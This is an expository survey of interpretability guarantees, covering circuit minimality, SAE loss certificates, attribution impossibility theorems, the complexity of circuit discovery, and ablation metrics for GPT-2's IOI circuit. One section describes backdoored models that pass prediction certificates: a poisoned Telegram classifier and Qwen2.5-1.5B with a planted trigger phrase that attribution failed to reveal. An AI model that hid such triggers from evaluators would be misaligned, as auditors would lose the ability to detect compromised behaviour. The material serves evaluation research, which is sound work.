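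The set of all six nodes is only quasi-minimal, because removing $v_1$ breaks the agreement but removing $v_6$ changes nothing. The paper's example is the first five nodes, but removing any one of them breaks the agreement, so that circuit is also locally minimal. Removing any single node from $v_1, v_2, v_3$ breaks the agreement, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together preserves it. Nothing can be removed from the pair $v_2, v_4$ without breaking the agreement, but the pair is twice as large as $v_1$ alone.

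The last two circuits share no nodes, but both match the network on every possible input. One obtains $x_2$ directly, and the other reconstructs it from $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$. So even if a circuit is guaranteed to match the network on every input and has no unnecessary parts, it may not be the only correct account of the behaviour.

The stronger kinds of minimal circuit take more checks to find. In a network of $n$ components, a binary search needs about $\log_2 n$ checks to find a quasi-minimal circuit, and repeated passes through the components need up to about $n^2$ to guarantee a locally minimal one. Adding components to a circuit that agrees with the network can break the agreement. In the example, $v_1$ alone agrees with the network, but $v_1$ and $v_2$ together do not. If adding components could never break the agreement, a single pass of $n$ checks would guarantee subset-minimality.

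Hadad and colleagues prove that it is true if the circuit has to satisfy both kinds of robustness at once and two further conditions hold. The patching region must include the input region, and for any mixture of activations from two inputs, some single input must produce the same activations. The second condition is so demanding that even the six-node network violates it, since $v_2$ and $v_3$ are always equal and no input makes one of them 0 and the other 1.

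Under the same assumption, if removing a group of components from the full network breaks the agreement, every agreeing circuit must contain at least one member of that group. A list of such groups therefore gives a lower limit on the size of any agreeing circuit, which shows how far a given circuit could be from the smallest possible one. In tests on single digit images, with groups of up to three neurons, some circuits from the single-pass search matched this limit.

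### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

Statistical guarantees can cover much larger models because they only require running the model on a sample of inputs. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) derive one for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They replace the activation at a chosen layer with the SAE's reconstruction and run the rest of the language model as usual. If the reconstruction has lost information the model needs, the model's predictions get worse.

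They measure loss in bits per token, a token being a word or part of a word. A model that gives the actual next token a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, and a uniform guess among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has a loss of 15.6 bits. A single very bad prediction could make the loss arbitrarily large, which would rule out a guarantee from a finite sample. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore mix a uniform guess into every prediction with weight $\alpha$. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the loss then varies within a range of

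$$\Delta = \log_2\left(1 + \frac{(1-\alpha)V}{\alpha}\right) \text{ bits}.$$

They also run the SAE on separate calibration text and record every feature that appears among the 64 strongest at any point. The certificate uses a proxy, which is the model with the SAE inserted and restricted to these recorded features. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true average loss $R(M)$ of the original model satisfies

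$$R(M) \le \hat{R}_{\text{proxy}} + \hat{g} + \Delta\hat{\eta} + \Delta\left(2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(6/\delta)}{2N}}\right).$$

The first term is the proxy's average loss on $N$ new sequences. The second, the reconstruction gap $\hat{g}$, is the average absolute difference between the model's loss with and without the SAE. The third term covers inputs that need a feature missing from the calibration text. Their share is $\hat{\eta}$, and the bound assumes the largest possible difference in loss for each. The rest of the bound accounts for sampling error, since all three quantities are estimated from a finite sample.

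For GPT-2's vocabulary and $\alpha = 0.1$, the range $\Delta$ is $\log_2(1 + 9 \times 50{,}257)$, or about 18.8 bits. With 10,000 sequences and 95% confidence, the sampling error is

$$18.8 \times \left(2\sqrt{\frac{\ln 60}{20{,}000}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 120}{20{,}000}}\right) \approx 18.8 \times 0.044 \approx 0.83 \text{ bits}.$$

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used $\alpha = 0.5$ in their experiments, which reduces this to 0.69 bits. They call a certificate non-vacuous if it is below the loss of a uniform guess.

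Non-vacuity is a weak requirement. Llama-3-8B has a loss of about 5.3 bits in these tests, against 17.0 for a uniform guess over its larger vocabulary. Any damage from the SAE counts roughly twice in the bound, once in the proxy's loss and once in the gap. If the other terms were negligible, an SAE could still add 5.8 bits to the loss without making the certificate vacuous. An increase of that size would typically make the correct token more than 50 times less probable.

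The results for Llama-3-8B depended heavily on the layer. The last column below gives the bound that would remain if the sampling error were zero.

| Layer | Reconstruction gap (bits) | Same most likely token with and without the SAE | Bound without sampling error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 8 | 9.86 | 0.0% | 25.24 |
| 12 | 6.84 | 14.7% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 5.45 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
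| 20 | 3.45 | 36.2% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 2.61 | 46.6% | 10.72 |
| 28 | 2.56 | 49.6% | 10.55 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

The certificates for layers 4 to 16 would remain vacuous with any amount of test data. The certificate for layer 20 is easily non-vacuous, although inserting the SAE there changes the model's most likely next token nearly two-thirds of the time. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that later layers do better because the immediate effect of the reconstructions is closer to that of the original activations, and because the remaining layers amplify the errors less. In GPT-2 Small, the certificates were similar across layers, so the pattern isn't general.

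The test itself may cause some of the damage. The Llama SAE normally keeps 192 features active, but the test allowed only 64 so that all the models could be compared on the same terms. A stricter version of the certificate became non-vacuous after about 1,000 sequences with 128 features, about 5,000 with 64, and about 774,000 with 16.

Testing the model directly is better for anyone who only wants to bound its loss. At layer 30, with 10,000 sequences, a direct test gives 5.50 bits, while the certificate gives 7.92. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this, but they argue for the certificate because its bound gets worse if the SAE's reconstruction changes the model's predictions, whereas a direct test would give the same result with a good SAE, a bad one or none at all.

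The gap alone measures how closely the SAE agrees with the model. At layer 30, the gap is 0.92 bits and its share of the sampling error is 0.26 bits, so the SAE changes the loss by less than about 1.2 bits on average. This limit shows agreement more clearly than the full bound, which combines the gap with the model's own loss.

The certificate applies to one model, one SAE, one layer and one source of text (short passages of English web text). It remained non-vacuous when the researchers replaced 15% of the tokens at random, but became vacuous on sequences of random tokens. Swapping all the labels on the SAE's features would leave every term in the bound unchanged, so the certificate is also not evidence that people understand the features.

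### Attribution that covers every perturbation

Feature attribution methods that work by changing parts of an image can try only a tiny fraction of the possible changes. An image divided into 64 segments, each of which can be switched on or off, has more than $10^{19}$ combinations. *Don't Lie to Me!*, by Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, presents EVA, a method that uses a verifier to cover all the changes in a region at once.

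Suppose a network classifies an image as a dog. EVA starts from the largest amount by which any other class's score could exceed the dog score when every pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$. Fel and colleagues call this the adversarial overlap. The verifier can't compute it exactly, but it can compute an upper limit, $\overline{AO}$. If the limit is zero or less, no change in the region can alter the classification. To score one part of the image, such as the dog's head, EVA computes the limit again with that part held fixed:

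$$\text{score}(\text{head}) = \overline{AO}(\text{all pixels free}) - \overline{AO}(\text{head fixed}).$$

A high score means that the classification is much harder to change when the head stays as it is.

The verifier is guaranteed to account for every change in the region. This guarantee doesn't extend to the scores, because each is the difference between two upper limits that may be loose by different amounts. For example, suppose the true overlap is 2 with all pixels free, 1 with the head fixed and 1.5 with the tail fixed, so the head matters more. If the verifier's limits are 5, 4.5 and 2, the head scores 0.5 and the tail scores 3, which reverses the order.

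Looseness affected the results. Fel and colleagues compared several ways of computing the limits on handwritten digits. The average limit fell from 4.58 with the loosest method to 1.55 with the tightest, and a correlation-based measure of faithfulness rose from 0.22 to 0.43. With the tightest limits, EVA did better than all eight other methods tested on the digits by three of the four measures. But even the tightest limits averaged above zero, so the verifier often couldn't rule out a changed classification.

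The full method required too much computation for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so Fel and colleagues estimated the range of activations near the end of the network from random samples and used the verifier only for the remaining layers. They acknowledge that this version gives up the guarantee. It still scored well, but there is no more reason to consider it complete than other methods that rely on sampling.

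### Two models with the same predictions

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) argue in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that tests of a model's predictions can't reveal the same problems as an agreement guarantee. If such tests could, the guarantee would be of little use to an auditor. The paper defines a prediction certificate as any quantity that depends only on the inputs, correct answers and model outputs in the certification data. Examples are accuracy and conformal coverage, which is how often a set of candidate answers includes the right one.

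Their theorem states that there are pairs of models, one sound and one compromised, that have identical prediction certificates but differ in their explanations and in how they perform after deployment. The differences can be made large. The proof uses an input feature $v$ that is zero throughout the certification data. The sound model calculates a score $s(x)$ and ignores $v$. The compromised model calculates

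$$s'(x) = s(x) + Wv,$$

where $W$ is a large hidden weight. The two scores are equal whenever $v = 0$, so every prediction certificate is the same for both models, however much data the evaluator collects. After deployment $v$ is sometimes 1, and the hidden weight then changes the answers. An explanation based on sensitivity, meaning how fast the score changes with each feature, exposes the difference because the sensitivity to $v$ is 0 in one model and $W$ in the other. In a small demonstration with $W = 8$, accuracy after deployment was 82% for the sound model and 41% for the compromised one.

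The theorem is correct, but its practical meaning depends on three assumptions.

The evaluator is not allowed to try inputs outside the certification data. An evaluator who could set $v = 1$ and see the score would discover $W$ with one query, without any access to the model's internals. In this example, then, being able to test inputs beyond the certification data matters more than being able to see the internals. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that evaluators with only black-box access can't certify a model against this kind of failure before deployment, but this is true only if they are limited to the certification data. That restriction is often realistic, since an evaluator who doesn't know the secret phrase that triggers a language model's hidden behaviour is unlikely to type it by chance.

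The explanation certificate also needs a trusted reference. Shakhovska and colleagues define fidelity as how close a model's sensitivity profile is to a reference profile, and their proof uses the sound model as the reference. This differs from faithfulness as most researchers use the word. The compromised model's explanation is perfectly faithful in this usual sense, since it correctly shows a weight of $W$ on $v$. The certificate detects departures from the reference, which can be harmless.

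One of their own experiments shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. They trained a classifier to predict which Telegram messages would be widely forwarded, and planted a rare cue in some of the training messages. With the strongest poisoning, adding the cue to other messages fooled the classifier 88% of the time. Coverage stayed at its target and measured accuracy rose from 73% to 89%. The distance from the reference profile closely tracked the attack's success, rising from 0.10 to 0.18. But their limit for a valid certificate is 0.20, so the poisoned classifier would have passed. Unpoisoned classifiers trained on only 300 messages had a distance of 0.33 and would have failed.

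The models in the proof are linear, so their sensitivity to $v$ is the same for every input, and an explanation computed on the certification data can reveal the hidden weight. If the compromised model instead computes $s(x) + W\max(0, v - \tfrac{1}{2})$, its score and sensitivities near $v = 0$ are identical to those of the sound model. The explanation would then miss the hidden weight, as the prediction certificates do.

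Shakhovska and colleagues found this in a real language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they fine-tuned on the Telegram task after planting a trigger phrase in the training messages of one class. Once 20% of those messages contained the phrase, the trigger worked 99% of the time, while coverage on clean text stayed between 0.88 and 0.90. Their attribution method also failed to reveal the trigger, because they had applied it only to text without the phrase.

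## Proofs of what explanations cannot reveal

Shakhovska and colleagues constructed pairs of models with identical test results and different explanations. Two models can also have identical explanations but respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this can happen with the most widely used kind of feature attribution whenever the models are as flexible as neural networks.

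### Complete and linear attribution

Many attribution methods compare the model's output on an input with its output on a baseline, such as a black image or the average over the training data. SHAP starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how the output changes at each step. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. Integrated Gradients instead moves all the features together, in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, and adds up the effect of each feature's slope along the way. In the formula given by *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a feature's score is the distance the feature moves multiplied by its average slope on the path. If $s_i(\alpha)$ is the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ after a fraction $\alpha$ of the path, the score is

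$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 s_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

Both methods are complete, which means the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baseline. Both are also linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. People often cite these properties as reasons to trust the methods.

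*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses a constant model to prove that completeness only makes sense relative to a baseline. A model that always outputs 5 uses none of its features, so every score should be 0. But if the scores had to add up to the output itself, they would total 5.

### Four models with one feature

Suppose a lender's model scores loan applications using one feature $t$, the applicant's savings on some scale. The baseline is 0 and the applicant has $t = 1$. With a single feature, completeness alone fixes the attribution at $f(1) - f(0)$. The four models below follow straight lines between the values shown and continue in the same direction beyond 1.

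| Model | $f(0)$ | $f(0.5)$ | $f(1)$ | Attribution | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Integrated Gradients gives model B an attribution of 1 because the slope is 4 over the first half of the path and −2 over the second, and $4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$. Models A and C also have an attribution of 1, but the three models respond differently to a change in savings. If the applicant's savings rise from 1 to 1.1, the loan score rises to 1.1 under model A, falls to 0.8 under model B, and stays the same under model C.

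Near the input, model D responds to savings as strongly as model B does, but a user might conclude from its attribution of 0 that it ignores savings. Bilodeau and colleagues found this inference in a published study of clinical trials, which interpreted Shapley values (the scores SHAP computes) close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

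Model C shows that completeness can conflict with what users want to know. If a method scores a feature 0 whenever small changes to it have no effect, it must give a 0 in model C, but completeness requires a 1. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that no method can satisfy both requirements.

### No guarantee of beating a guess

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has when one feature changes by up to $\delta$, for example whether the output rises or falls. A test is any rule that takes the attribution scores and returns a probability of answering "falls". Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of that answer for any falling model, and its false alarm rate is the highest probability of that answer for any rising model. The theorem states that, for every complete and linear method and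 every such rule,

$$\text{sensitivity} \le \text{false alarm rate}.$$

Models A and B have the same attributions, so any rule based on them outputs "falls" with the same probability $q$ for both. The rule's sensitivity is at most $q$ because model B falls, and its false alarm rate is at least $q$ because model A rises. A user would do at least as well by ignoring the model and guessing "falls" with probability $q$.

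The argument also works with many features. If a model depends on only one of them, linearity and completeness force every other feature's score to zero, and that feature's score is the model's output on the input minus its average output on the baseline. Changing the model far from the input changes that average without affecting its behaviour near the input. So for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both.

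The theorem rests on two assumptions. The baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and a single training example outside it is enough. The set of possible models must also include ones that behave in the specified way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks can represent such models. If the user knows that the model is linear, the theorem does not apply, and the user can recover the model's slopes exactly from the attributions.

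This is a worst-case result, so it leaves open how often attributions mislead people about the networks that training actually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence on that. They calculate that for simple models of the form $f(t) = at^n - t$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the attribution at $t = 1$ has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. (The calculation needs a baseline that averages zero, a condition missing from the proposition. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline value of 0.8, the sign is wrong only about 2% of the time.)

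The experiments are more persuasive. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to measure how each network behaved. In almost every case, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, but the features were single pixels, and users more often ask about larger regions.

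### Gradients and direct queries

The gradient at $t = 1$ is 1 for model A and −2 for model B, so it distinguishes them. For any one smooth model with a nonzero slope, the gradient correctly predicts whether a small enough change will raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues present this as a guarantee for whole classes of differentiable models, but that guarantee needs a limit on how quickly the models' slopes can change. Without that limit, some models can change direction so soon after the input that no single size of change is safe for all of them.

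A user can also run the model on nearby inputs. At 0.9 and 1.1, model A outputs 0.9 and 1.1, while model B outputs 1.2 and 0.8. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that random queries of this kind can detect whether a model responds to a feature, with no false alarms and any desired sensitivity, provided the model's steepness has a known limit. In their example, a watermark occupies ten pixels of an X-ray. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a 5% change in those pixels can move the output by more than 1%.

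The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. Direct queries therefore suit an evaluator who already suspects the watermark, but are of little use for finding unsuspected shortcuts.

### When a local explanation is informative

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) apply a weaker standard, asking only whether an explanation adds any information to the prediction it explains. The user starts with a set of models that could be the real one. The prediction rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. The paper calls an explanation informative if, for a random sample of other inputs, it has some chance of ruling out a pattern of predictions that the original prediction left possible.

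Besides gradients and SHAP, they study anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a simple rule that covers an input, given with the share of covered cases that have the same label as that input. A counterfactual is another input with a different label.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even one with limited slopes | slopes are limited and can change only at a limited rate |
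| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has limited depth |
| Anchor | a decision tree of any depth, when the rule has exceptions | the tree has limited depth, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree has limited depth, or no closer input has a different label |

Very small irregularities in a model are enough to make its gradient uninformative about its predictions. If a model is exactly linear, one prediction and one gradient determine it. If it may also have tiny wiggles, a wiggle at the input where the gradient is taken could produce any slope there without changing the predictions on any sampled input, so the gradient doesn't rule out any possible predictions on those inputs.

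The gradient can certify how the output changes for nearby inputs if there is a known limit on how fast the slope changes. Suppose the slope at $t = 1$ is −2 and can change by at most 1 per unit of $t$. If $t$ rises by $d$, the output changes by $-2d$, with an error of at most $d^2/2$, so a rise of 0.1 lowers the output by between 0.195 and 0.205. Establishing such a limit for a deep network is difficult and requires either a verifier or a constraint during training.

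Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, because a flexible model can match each explanation by changing only in a tiny region. For anchors, the proof requires rules that don't overlap. The results are compatible with the everyday experience of learning something about a model from many examples, because they count a model as excluded only if it has become impossible. The case where a model has merely become unlikely is left for later work. The theorems cover tabular data, and Günther and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for debugging and exploration.

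### Ranking correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when two features are strongly correlated, a ranking of features by overall importance can't both be correct for each model and stay the same after retraining, unless it declares the two tied. This is because training can produce equally good models that rely mainly on one feature or mainly on the other, and a correct ranking must differ between them. In their example of a credit model, income and debt-to-income ratio each come first in about half of 20 training runs that differ only in their random seed.

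Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the scores of at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%, but left interchangeable features tied. An explanation of one particular set of weights can still be correct, but the instability matters when a lender retrains its model and keeps the old certificate, or when someone reads the ranking as a fact about borrowers.

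### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

The theorems of Bilodeau and Günther and their colleagues apply to a user who sees only predictions and explanations. An evaluator who has the weights knows exactly which model is being evaluated and could in principle answer any question about it, but the computation may be infeasible. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how much computation it takes to answer various questions about circuits in multilayer perceptrons.

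Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a single input is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit takes one run, but no efficient algorithm can find such a circuit in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Trying every subset of 100 neurons would take about $10^{30}$ runs. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow, or if the circuit can be slightly larger than the smallest one.

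Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit becomes difficult. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that pass tests on a dataset often fail elsewhere.

Finding a small set of neurons that overlaps every circuit capable of producing a behaviour is another hard problem, and one that would matter more to a safety evaluator. Ablating such a set would certainly disrupt the behaviour, however many backup circuits the network had. Without such a set, an evaluator who ablates one circuit can't rule out that another will take over.

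Some weaker questions are easy to answer. An efficient algorithm can find a quasi-minimal circuit, the weakest of the four kinds that Hadad and colleagues distinguish. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular automated method, which removes one component at a time, gives interesting results because it is well suited to this easier problem. Checking whether a behaviour survives every possible ablation within a small group of neurons is also feasible, since ten neurons have only 1,024 subsets.

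Explanations based on input features face similar obstacles. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies the smallest set of input features that guarantees a given output. Finding this set is easy for a perceptron, which only compares a weighted sum with a threshold, but NP-hard for decision trees and harder still for multilayer networks. Adolfi and colleagues show that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

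These results also concern the worst case. Hadad and colleagues proved that some of their circuits for individual images of digits were as small as possible, though their network had only 31 neurons. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier in general, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a model can contain planted flaws that no efficient inspection can find, even with full access to the weights. This shows that such models can exist, but not that they are common.

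### Whether guarantees require a model built for them

Rudin argues against explaining opaque models partly because a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Madsen and colleagues argue more specifically that ordinary training rewards only accurate predictions, so there is no particular reason for a model's internal variables to match human concepts or for its outputs on inputs with missing parts to be meaningful.

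Steerling-8B, the model they built, deals with the second problem by training on text with some of the words masked. When an evaluator masks a word to measure its effect, the input therefore resembles the training data. In an ordinary model, part of the change in output may occur only because the model was not trained on masked text. Madsen and colleagues also report that the concept layer reduced performance only slightly, and that the reduction did not grow across three orders of magnitude of training computation.

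The theorems give this position some support. When the model could be any function in a very flexible class, most of the explanations that Günther and colleagues studied are informative only if the user also knows that the model is simple in some respect. Someone who trains a model under constraints can know this from the start.

Some post-hoc explanations also carry guarantees, including the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues and the verified circuits of Hadad and colleagues, although only for small networks. Rudin's argument doesn't rule out these guarantees, because an explanation can omit most of a model and still support an exactly true claim about one property, such as a lower limit on accuracy.

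Explanations can be uninformative even when a model has a readable structure. Generalised additive models, a standard type of interpretable model, add up one curve per feature. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to such a model exactly, yet Günther and colleagues prove that the scores are uninformative if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged. A user who has the curves can still read them directly, which is the real advantage of these models. Barceló and colleagues' result on decision trees is a similar warning, since people usually consider trees easy to interpret.

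Labels are another weakness. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Someone who changed the variable could correctly predict the effect from the model's arithmetic, but the label would mislead them about what they had changed. Madsen and colleagues guarantee only specified kinds of attribution, and do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

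Published defences of post-hoc methods mostly concern their usefulness. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also saw maps of the image regions that influenced the system. They add that doctors' accounts of their decisions often don't match how they made them, and that patients rely on doctors anyway.

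The experiment is good evidence about radiologists using that system. But it measured their diagnoses, which the maps could have helped without being faithful, so the result can't certify what the system relied on. Hatherley and colleagues themselves accept that explanations may not reveal reliance on spurious correlations. The comparison with doctors has a similar limit. The case for trusting a doctor's judgement rests largely on past results, and the equivalent for a model is a behavioural test.

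In *Position: In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Oh (2024) defends post-hoc methods as scientific tools. Oh argues that an explanation can be deliberately simplified, like many scientific models, as long as researchers state its limits and test the hypotheses it suggests against independent evidence. Oh concedes that post-hoc explanations come without performance guarantees and, citing Bilodeau and colleagues, does not defend methods that do no better than random attribution. SHAP was close to guessing on some tasks and may be useful on others, so researchers would have to test a method on their own kind of question before relying on Oh's argument.

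## Experiments that intervene inside the model

Much of what researchers know about testing explanations by ablation and patching comes from one small circuit in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model can complete a sentence like "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). In 2023, Kevin Wang and others published a circuit of attention heads for this task. They measured success by the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one.

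### Replacing activations

An ablation can replace a component's activation with zero, with its average over a set of prompts or, in resample ablation, with its activation on another prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that these replacements remove different information. If every prompt in the set calls for a name, the average keeps the information that a name comes next and loses only which name, while zero removes both.

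Activation patching often uses a deliberately chosen second prompt. A tester might run the model on "The Louvre is in", store one layer's activation, and insert it while the model processes "The Prado is in". If the answer changes from Madrid to Paris, the inserted activation carries information that can determine the answer.

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests more detailed explanations that specify what each component responds to. Suppose the explanation is that a certain head responds only to whether the repeated name came first or second. Its activation from any other prompt with the same order should then work equally well. The tester replaces the head's activation with one from a random prompt with the same order, replaces everything irrelevant under the explanation with activations from arbitrary prompts, and measures the model's performance.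 A large drop in performance counts against the explanation. Unchanged performance is weaker evidence in its favour, since two mistakes can cancel each other out.

The full method treats every path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Even when all the heads in a layer count as one block, GPT-2 Small has 24 blocks, and a path can go through or around each, which gives about 16.8 million paths.

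### Two scores and a redundant model

Let $m$ be a measure of performance such as the average logit difference. Write $N$ for the full model, $C$ for the circuit with everything else ablated, $N \setminus C$ for the model with only the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ for the model with everything ablated. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{m(N)-m(N\setminus C)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

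These are the sufficiency and necessity scores of Barez and colleagues, except that the baseline is the fully ablated model's score instead of zero. Many papers call the sufficiency score faithfulness.

Suppose a model outputs A OR B, and both components are on.

| Ablated components | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |

If either of two components, A and B, can produce the model's output alone, a tester who ablates one at a time sees no change and wrongly concludes that neither matters. A search that removes components one after another, without restoring them, drops A, finds that the output now depends on B, and returns only B as the circuit. That circuit has a sufficiency of 1 because B can produce the output alone, but a comprehensiveness of 0 because A can still produce the output when B is removed. Only the circuit containing both components scores 1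 on both measures.

In GPT-2 Small's published indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, three "name mover" heads write the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found partial compensation for many individual heads in later layers of another model, Pythia-1B, measured on a million tokens of its training text.

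Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if each component is measured separately in the intact model. They therefore measure every head's effect twice, with the name movers present and with them ablated, and rank heads by the increase. In the OR example, B's effect rises from 0 to 1 when A is removed. This ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they ablated other sets of three heads that did similar damage instead of the name movers, the figure dropped to about 40%. The method requires the primary components to be known already, so it can't find the backups of an undiscovered circuit.

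In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that such components are dormant. Suppose one component adds 4 to the logit difference. A second, which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight, subtracts a quarter of whatever the first adds, and the rest of the model adds 2, for a total of 5. Ablating the first component also ends the subtraction, so the total falls by 3 instead of 4. No component has switched on, although the smaller drop makes it look as if one has added the missing 1.

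One experiment tested whether components downstream of a signal act as backups, which respond only when the signal changes past some threshold, or as counterweights, which respond in proportion to the change. It varied the signal's strength in steps instead of deleting it, in four models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at two others fairly well. In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, all as counterweights.

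Gong and colleagues also found that performance drops sharply if they ablate the name movers and freeze the compensating heads at their normal outputs. This fits either account, since a frozen counterweight keeps subtracting. The distinction matters when evaluating whether ablation has disabled a behaviour, because a backup can keep the behaviour going, whereas a counterweight only makes the measured drop smaller than the component's direct contribution.

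### Statistical tests of published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested how well six circuits matched an ideal. Two came from tiny transformers compiled from short programs, so the right circuit was known. The other four came from trained models: the IOI circuit, one that completes a range of years, one that continues repeated sequences (induction), and one that fills in Python documentation (docstrings).

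The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher on a random prompt. In the independence test, the model's scores with the circuit removed should be statistically unrelated to its scores when intact. The minimality test compares the effect of removing each connection in the circuit with the effect of removing a connection from a randomly added path, which presumably does nothing.

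| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Year ranges | fail | fail | fail |

A circuit passes these tests when the data do not show a departure from the ideal, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure, so a failure is more informative than a pass. They could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit, and half of those in the year-range circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

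The circuits did much better when compared with random ones. The IOI and year-range circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. Comprehensiveness was harder to interpret because, with patched values, ablating the whole model did less damage on these two tasks than ablating only the circuit. The anomaly disappeared with zero ablation, so Shi and colleagues warn against judging a circuit by this kind of test alone.

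### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues systematically studied how the choice of ablation method affects a circuit's score. "Interpretability in the Wild" had reported that the IOI circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference, using mean ablation of whole components at particular word positions. Replacing activations with resampled values instead of means gave lower scores. Ablating connections instead of whole components gave higher scores, with a median well above 100% in the version closest to the published hypothesis. Ablating at every word position lowered the score again.

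The circuit's score, which is its logit difference as a percentage of the full model's, depends even on the order of averaging. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the model, a score of 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

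One of the compiled transformers shows why there may be no correct choice of ablation. The model outputs the proportion of x's in a sequence so far, and one of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with identical information. When Miller and colleagues scored three automated search methods, the methods looked faulty against the zero-ablation circuit and perfect against the resampling circuit. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform.

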